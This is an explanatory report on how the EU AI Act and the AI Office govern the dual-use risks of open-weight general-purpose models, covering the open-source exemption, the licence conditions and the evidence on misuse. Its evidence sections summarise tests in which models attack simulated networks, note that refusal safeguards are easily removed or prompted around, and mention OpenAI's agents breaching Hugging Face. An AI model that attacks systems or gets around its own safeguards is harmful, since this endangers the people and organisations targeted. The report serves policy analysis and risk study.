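# The EU AI Office's powers over dual-use risks of open-source general-purpose AI models

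## The AI Act, the AI Office and the kinds of rule the Commission can make

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or software that sorts job applications, and it imposes stricter duties on products that could do more harm. Chapter V covers the large models on which many of those products are built. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises the companies that develop these models through its internal unit, the AI Office.

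Some of those companies publish their models for anyone to download. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, calls balancing the benefits and risks of open release "an important but difficult question". It says open release can bring large benefits to society, including safety research, but also makes protective measures easier to get around or remove. A model that helps a chemist or a network administrator may also help someone make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's computers, and nobody can recall the model once it is public.

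### Models, providers and open weights

A model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the model can continue a text, write code or describe a picture. A company can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send in requests, which allows it to watch for abuse, filter answers and close accounts. If it publishes the file instead, anyone who downloads it can run and retrain the model on their own machines without the company knowing.

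A model is open-weight if its weights are published, whatever its licence. To count as open-source under Article 53(2) of the Act, it must also have a free and open-source licence, and its developer must publish information on its architecture and use. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, unless they fall in the higher of the two tiers described below.

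Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models. Point 63 of the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page describes such a model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. As a rule of thumb, under Recital 98 (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law), a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. A self-supervised model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

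The duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, and making it available means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A company that gives its weights away is therefore still a provider. The European Commission counts a first download in the EU as placing on the market, just as it counts access through a cloud service. The duties apply wherever the company is based, so a laboratory in California or Hangzhou that releases weights on the EU market has the same duties as one in Paris. Because the supply must be part of a commercial activity, a student who posts a home-made model with no business behind it would seem not to place it on the market.

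### All models, and models with systemic risk

The lower tier covers every general-purpose model. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. None of these four duties requires the provider to check whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

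That question arises only in the upper tier, for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A model enters this tier if its capabilities are high enough, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), or if the Commission designates it by decision.

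The Act's definition of systemic risk creates a particular difficulty for open models. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Each time a competitor releases a better model, an open-weight model has a weaker claim to be among the most advanced, even though it remains just as useful to someone planning a poisoning. The European Commission reads the Act as also covering models with an equivalent impact, and it has accepted that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, for example because very many people use them or because other software extends what they can do.

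### What the AI Office is in law

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, four months before the Act received its final approval. The Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Article 3(47) of the Act describes it as a "function" of the Commission and states that every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission.

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 88*). In practice, the Office's staff read the documents, talk to the companies and run the tests, but formal orders, fines and decisions to move a model into the upper tier are legally acts of the Commission. Because the Commission's powers are exclusive, a national authority worried about an open-weight model cannot open its own Chapter V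 case against the provider.

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes enforcement of the Act as a hybrid, shared between the member states and the Commission. An amending law of July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), changed how they divide the supervision of AI systems, as distinct from models. The AI Office now has sole charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, and of systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If a small firm downloads open weights and builds a chatbot on them, the Commission supervises the provider of the model, and a national authority will normally supervise the firm's chatbot. The amendment also let the Office's officials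 enter business premises and copy records, but only for the supervision of systems. It did not change the articles on enforcement against model providers.

The Office also gets advice from the scientific panel, the Act's independent expert advisory body. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel had 60 members and had recently met for the first time when enforcement began in August 2026.

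### When the rules began to apply

The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, approved it on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. It was published on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024, though very little of it applied on that day. The definitions took effect in February 2025, and the duties of model providers on 2 August 2025.

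For the first year the Commission could not penalise providers for breaching those duties, because its enforcement powers over models started only on 2 August 2026. In the meantime the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with providers how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as still the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not enough. Those powers are so new that there is very little practice to judge them by. They allow the Commission to demand information and access to a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, impose fines and, as the most severe measure, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

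Under Article 111(3), providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider of an open-weight model published in July 2025 therefore has two years to meet the rules, while the provider of one published that September had to comply immediately. People can download and alter the older model during those two years. The Omnibus postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

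### Two meanings of "dual-use"

People who write about AI safety use "dual-use" for a civilian capability that someone can turn to harm. The standard example is finding flaws in software, which defenders do to repair them and attackers do to exploit them. In this sense, a dual-use risk is the risk that a model with legitimate uses also helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks.

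In trade law, "dual-use" has an older and more technical meaning. It describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, which an exporter may need a licence to send out of the EU. The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 contains a long list of these items. A model that is dual-use in the first sense may not be on that list, which can also include items that pose no risk the AI Act addresses.

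The AI Act bases its rules for models on neither meaning of "dual-use". None of the 68 definitions in the original Article 3 covers the term, and the two that the Omnibus added concern company size. Recital 110, which explains what systemic risks might be, comes closest to describing the problem, but it doesn't use the term either. In the text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks include a model lowering "barriers to entry", including for the development, acquisition or use of weapons. The cyber risks concern offensive capabilities that help with discovering vulnerabilities, exploiting them, or using them in an operation. The recital attributes this list to "international approaches" and includes it with several other dangers, among them disinformation and models that copy themselves.

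According to the same recital, systemic risks depend partly on "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails", two factors that fit open models closely. Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can try to train the refusals away. The legislators were therefore aware of this mechanism in 2024, although they did not mention open weights in this passage.

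A recital helps a court or an official interpret the articles, but it creates no duty by itself. Providers must therefore address weapons and cyber risks only under the articles on systemic risk, which apply only to the upper tier of models. In line with this, the Commission's August 2026 notice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

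### The order of EU rules

Whether the Commission can repair a weakness in these rules by itself depends on the kind of rule that stands in the way. From strongest to weakest, the instruments are these:

| Instrument | Who makes it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (the AI Act itself) | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Binding and directly applicable in every member state |
| Delegated act (Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU) | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Binding; can amend or supplement non-essential parts of the regulation |
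| Implementing act (Article 291 of the same treaty) | Commission, under the control of a committee of member states | Binding; sets uniform conditions for applying the regulation but cannot change it |
| Guidelines | Commission | Not binding; they show how the Commission reads the law |
| Code of practice | Independent experts with providers and others, with the AI Office's help | Voluntary; a way for providers to show compliance |

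Individual decisions, such as a fine or the designation of one model as a systemic risk, fall outside this order. Each decision binds the company it is addressed to and makes no general rule.

Delegated acts are the Commission's strongest tool because they can change the wording of the law. The Commission gives the compute threshold as an example of something it may adapt this way, but stresses that in general only the legislative procedure can amend the Act. Parliament and Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. A stricter limit is that delegated acts can change only "non-essential" elements of the law. The EU's Court of Justice reserves political choices to the legislature, so a delegated act that made one would be open to challenge.

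The original Act let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act and so give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union abolished this power in the Omnibus, reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and carry no presumption of conformity. Descriptions from before July 2026, including the Commission's own questions and answers, still mention it. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. Under Article 56(9), it can still lay down common rules by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate.

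Guidelines and codes are quicker to make, and both have existed for models since July 2025. The Guidelines explain, among other things, who counts as a provider. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes steps that satisfy Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission may take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. Neither can change the Act. The Commission also stated in its questions and answers that the Code does not cover the definitions of key concepts, the thresholds for systemic risk, how the AI Office enforces the rules, or fines.

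*Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank the Elcano Royal Institute, stress-tested the Act's provisions against deliberate misuse of AI and found their coverage uneven. For open models, the Commission can close some of the gaps with the instruments it already has, while others need a new law from Parliament and Council. The Commission can change the compute threshold in Article 51, because Article 97 includes this among its delegated powers. Article 97 lists no power over the open-source exemption in Article 53(2), so repealing the exemption would take an amendment to the Act. Amending the Act is slow but possible. The Omnibus began as a Commission proposal in 2025, and Parliament and Council had both approved it by the end of June 2026. Most of the gaps fall between these two cases, and whether the Commission can close them depends on how much it can change through an annex, a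 guideline or a new reading of a definition.

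## What is known about misuse of open-weight models

The more danger open weights add, the more the weaknesses in the AI Act matter. Attackers can also use closed models, search engines and textbooks, and researchers call the danger an open model adds beyond these its marginal risk. Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests, which measure what a model can do but not how often people have used it to do harm.

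### How far open models trail closed ones

The companies with the most capable models keep the weights private, so a dangerous skill usually appears first in a model whose developer controls access. This gives defenders time to prepare before an open model catches up.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

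The estimated lag depends heavily on how "not significantly better" is defined. Index scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, which means a model that is probably still behind can pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

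Epoch AI warns that the index may still understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse. A general index also cannot show how close an open model has come to closed ones on a particular dangerous skill.

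The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied only cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) concluded that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

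Most of the data came from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest usually require ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

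AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the leaders in cyber skills. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than AISI's headline range.

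AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. The lag measured in these tests does not predict how soon open models will make the same gains.

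A lag measured in months also does not reflect differences in price. At the developers' advertised rates, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure fell, but Epoch AI's four months is slightly more than the three it found for January 2023 to October 2025. Estimates differ even for a single model. For GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on a version of the index that measures cyber skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,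 researchers say*. The difference may be due to the two organisations' different tests.

### What the newest open models can do in cyber tests

According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model earns points for how far it gets towards taking control through each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

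Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, a little more than in CAISI's earlier test. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

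K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though. The two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone has first given it access to the network and directs it to attack. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best of them in seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but trying was easy in the simulation because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

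Z.ai itself warned about GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The security firm Irregular later ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, but the two sets of attacks were not identical.

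Anthropic found a much smaller gap. In its tests, GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 12% of attempts and Anthropic's Mythos in 14%. Anthropic sells closed models in competition with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to the most capable models, so its comparison needs independent confirmation. CAISI's results provide some of that confirmation, since CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far.

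In late October 2026, Epoch AI published a test closer to real conditions. The code for a Firefox security fix can become public before users receive the update that contains it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### The evidence on biology

None of this evidence can be extended to biological weapons, and AISI says that its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. This finding is about the most advanced models in general, not open-weight models in particular, and someone would still have to do the laboratory work to make a weapon.

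In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps with that work. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks of the kind involved in producing a virus, and assigned each person to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet. The main measure was the share of people who completed the core sequence of tasks. It was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group, which was not a significant difference.

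After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest reduction, no effect and more than a doubling. Because the analysis was unplanned, it supports running a larger trial but does not prove a benefit. The null result does not rule out a moderate effect either, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed one.

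The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results may not apply to those of late 2026. It also compared AI with the internet, whereas the dispute about open weights is partly about how open models compare with closed ones. There is some evidence on how readily each kind answers. When CAISI put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look dangerous on this test.

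### Safeguards, and what publication makes permanent

Refusal training is the only protection available to closed models that necessarily comes with every copy of an open model, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo it easily. In May 2026, the Financial Times reported on tests that found the safeguards of open models could be removed quickly.

Some safeguards do little even when nobody has tampered with them. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that CAISI had written to sound plainly malicious, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack on software. Security professionals do the same work for legitimate reasons, so a model that refuses only when bad intent is obvious will let much of this work through. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such tasks either. In the Anthropic study mentioned above, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*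 (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that simple techniques often defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards.

CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it used only prompts to try to get past the safeguards and did not alter the weights. A finding that an open model "refuses most harmful requests" applies only to the version the provider published, not to versions other people have made from it.

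Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, points out that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model or ensure that they all receive safety updates. The provider also cannot monitor private copies or cut off a dangerous user. If a model turns out to be unexpectedly good at attacking power stations, the developer of a closed model can quickly switch off access, whereas the developer of an open model can delete its own download page but not the copies that others already have. Any precaution that depends on the provider's control therefore has to come before release.

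### The case for openness

Restricting open models would also mean losing some benefits. An organisation can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its work and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can inspect the weights directly, which some safety research requires, including work by AISI's own staff. The *International AI Safety Report* also credits open weights with making flaws easier for outsiders to find. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers only because Z.ai had published it.

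Supporters also make an economic and political case for open weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists competition, faster innovation and a wider distribution of power among the benefits. If only a few companies can offer advanced models, everyone else must accept their prices and rules. It is harder to measure how much open weights have done to prevent this than to score a model on a cyber test, so people who rely on test scores can easily undervalue this benefit.

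Supporters argue that open models also help cyber defenders. Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

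Defenders don't always need public weights, either. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before any comparable model was openly available, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But such a programme gives a head start only to the defenders the company chooses. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may have to rely on models that anyone can download.

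### Whether only the added risk should count

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out the marginal-risk argument, which holds that blocking an open model prevents no harm and sacrifices its benefits if a closed model or a web search would have helped an attacker just as much. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk. Under the report's definition, marginal risk can also be negative, for example if an open model helps defenders more than attackers.

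The 2024 paper proposes a six-step analysis. For attacks on hospital computers, for example, an analyst would first specify who the attackers are and how they might use a model. The analyst would then estimate the danger that exists without open models and the strength of current defences, show what the published weights add to that danger, assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and finally state the assumptions and uncertainties.

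Few studies do all of this. The paper surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including biological and cyber threats, and found that earlier research had mostly not measured the added risk clearly. This doesn't show that the risk is low. The paper did judge the added risk to be low for software that finds vulnerabilities automatically, based on experience with earlier waves of technology. But models have since gone from finding flaws to building complete attacks, and the paper predicted that the risk would change as capabilities and defences did. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

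Comparing capabilities alone can also mislead. When CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, they ran the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. An attacker with an ordinary account gets the safeguarded version, so an open model that scores lower in testing may still be more useful to a criminal.

How much risk a new model appears to add also depends on the baseline. If an analyst compares each open model with the one before it, the step from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 looks modest, and the next step may too. Together, such steps could add up to an increase in risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. Comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the date.

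The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends basing precautions for an open model on how it compares with the most capable closed models, with the most intensive testing for open models that exceed them. None of the open models in the tests above exceeds them. If that were the only trigger, Kimi K3 would not have received the strictest checks, even though it can take over a small network without help once it is inside. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has a similar weakness.

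## What the open-source exemption removes and what it leaves

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from three duties. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or give information to companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there.

### The duties that fall away

Article 53(2) removes the two documentation duties. The first, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, normally requires a provider to keep a record of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluation found, and to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI of the Act sets the record's minimum content. Taylor Wessing's law firm summary, *Obligations on GPAI providers*, says this includes the model's intended tasks, any acceptable use policy, the release date and the number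 of parameters. The annex also covers the computing resources used in training, on which the Act's presumption of systemic risk depends. The second duty normally requires the provider to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.

The legislators reasoned that an open model is already transparent. Under recital 102 (*Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*, ai-act-law.eu), a model counts as highly transparent if its provider publishes the weights and information on its architecture and use. This reasoning is fair for the architecture and the number of parameters, which anyone can find in the downloaded files. But the files do not show how much computing power the provider used or what its tests found.

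Article 54(6) removes the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before release. Under Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers reasoned requests from the AI Office. The Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the Office why. The open models that did best in the cyber tests described above came from Chinese companies, so losing a contact within the EU may hinder the AI Office more than losing the documents.

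Every provider must still have a copyright policy, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that these duties remain because an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data the provider used or how it complied with copyright law. Providers of open-source models must also cooperate with the authorities under Article 53(3), and the AI Office can request information from them under separate powers.

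Article 2 of the Act contains another open-source exemption, for finished AI systems. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls it surprisingly limited because it does not cover prohibited or high-risk systems. The exemption does not change the duties of model providers.

### What the licence must allow

To qualify for the exemption, a model needs a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these four rights. If any of them is missing, the provider must meet the full set of duties.

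To qualify for the exemption, a provider must let anyone obtain the model without paying. It must also promise not to charge for using the model or restrict it through intellectual property rights. People must be free to change the model and to share the original or their modified version. The licence may require them to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms.

The European Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

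- limits to research or non-commercial use
- bans on passing the model on
- restrictions that start above a certain number of users, such as a requirement to get an additional licence
- separate commercial licences for specific uses

A licence may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular users. A developer can therefore forbid people from using its model to make nerve agents and keep the exemption, but the Commission does not require such a ban. The ban would probably do little to prevent misuse, since the threat of a copyright claim is unlikely to deter someone who is planning a poisoning.

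The Commission lets providers verify who downloads the model, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. This is also weak protection, because the licence must allow verified users to pass the weights on to others.

### Payment and published information

A provider that makes money from the model itself loses the exemption. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page counts technical support and other services related to the model as ways of monetising it. Read literally, this wording could exclude almost any company that publishes a model and sells help with running it.

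In the Guidelines, the European Commission reads the recital more generously. Optional paid support and premium versions with extra features don't count as monetisation, provided the model stays free and usable without them. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of company, don't count either. The provider loses the exemption if users have to buy support to get the model, if academics use it free but businesses pay, or if the model is available only on the provider's own platform and users must pay or see paid advertising there.

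The Commission's Guidelines are stricter than the recital on personal data. The recital allows a provider to use personal data to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability, but the Guidelines allow this only for security. The Guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice could decide differently on either point.

The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. In the European Commission's view, the usage information includes at least the kinds of input and output, the capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build the model into other software. The provider can keep the training data and training code secret, and the Commission does not ask for the results of any tests for dangerous capabilities.

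### Four licences from 2025 and 2026

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) does not meet the conditions for the open-source exemption. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Meta's use policy for Llama 4, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, also withholds rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people living in the EU and companies based there. This conflicts with the Commission's view that anyone interested must be able to obtain the model.

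Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, also fails to qualify for the exemption. Under the licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, a company that sells others access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. This closely matches the Commission's example of separate commercial licences. The software developer Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot consistently calls the model "open weight" and doesn't claim that the licence is open source.

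The licence of its predecessor, Kimi K2, is a harder case. Its one unusual clause, as Willison quotes it, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The Commission permits requirements to credit the developer but objects to restrictions that depend on the number of users. The Guidelines do not settle the question, but K2 probably passes because Moonshot requires large companies only to give credit, not to pay or seek permission.

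Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, clearly meets the exemption's licence condition. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, calls this a true open-source licence but does not consider the model fully open source, because Meta did not release the training data or code (Saini, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). The AI Act does not require Meta to release them.

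These results have little to do with how dangerous a model is. K3 fails the test because of a licence clause about other companies' revenue, not because it could attack a small simulated network by itself. If Moonshot had published the same weights under Apache 2.0, the licence would have passed. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, so K3 may belong in the upper tier anyway, where the licence makes no difference.

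### The duties in each tier

The exemption ends once a model is classified as posing systemic risk. Under recital 104, an open licence and published weights are not a sufficient reason to excuse the provider of such a model from its obligations. The provider must then prepare the required documentation, appoint an authorised representative if it is based outside the EU, and meet the safety duties of Article 55.

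In the table, "closed" includes open-weight models that do not meet the conditions for the exemption, such as those with a licence like K3's.

| Duty | Open-source, no systemic risk | Closed, no systemic risk | Open-source, systemic risk | Closed, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
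| Representative in the EU (providers based elsewhere) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating the model, and assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
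| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting the model against cyberattack | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Providers of closed models below the upper tier do not have to assess weapons or cyber risks either, so repealing the exemption would do little to reduce those risks. Without the exemption, the provider of a small open model would have to describe its training and testing, and might need a representative in the EU. It would still not have to test whether the model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent. Article 53 requires a record of the model's evaluation but does not require this test, so a provider that never ran it would have no result to report.

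The exemption could still make it harder for the AI Office to check whether a model belongs in the upper tier, because the Office needs to know the training compute. A provider that believes its open-source model falls below the threshold has no duty under Article 53 to document that figure. The Office can ask for it, but may have to rely on an estimate that the provider makes long after training.

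### Whether the exemption is too wide or too narrow

While Parliament was working on the Act, the draft excluded all open-source general-purpose models from the proposed exemption. In Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023), eight organisations, including Hugging Face, GitHub and Creative Commons, asked the members of Parliament in charge of the text to remove that clause, so that the exemption would cover these models unless someone used them commercially or in high-risk settings.

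The final Act exempts open-source models from only some duties, and only if they fall below the upper tier of models with systemic risk. The legislators explain in recital 104 that transparency does not excuse a provider from dealing with systemic risk. Their reasoning is strong for dual-use risks, because transparency does not stop an attacker from removing a model's refusals.

Open Future, a think tank that had signed the 2023 letter, then criticised the final text for the opposite reason. Its *A Frankenstein-like approach* calls the exemption for general-purpose models problematic and warns of "open washing", in which companies call a model open while withholding much of what went into it. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, similarly objects that the Act's minimal definition guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model.

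On 10 April 2025, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Its letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), warned that mislabelled models would affect enforcement of the Act. The Guidelines, published three months later, answer some of this criticism by ruling out licences like Llama 4's. However, they do not require providers to publish training data. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) still calls the definition of open-source AI "unsettled" and recommends that the EU fund only projects that at least meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

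The more duties the open-source label removes, the more a company gains by claiming it. A March 2025 draft of the Code of Practice made acceptable use policies optional, which was discussed on the Open Source Initiative's forum in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*. One participant argued that relief for open-source models alone would have made open washing (falsely presenting a model as open source) much more attractive. The original poster replied that the draft had made the policies optional for all general-purpose models. A stricter definition of open source would also reduce open washing, and more providers would then have to hand over documents.

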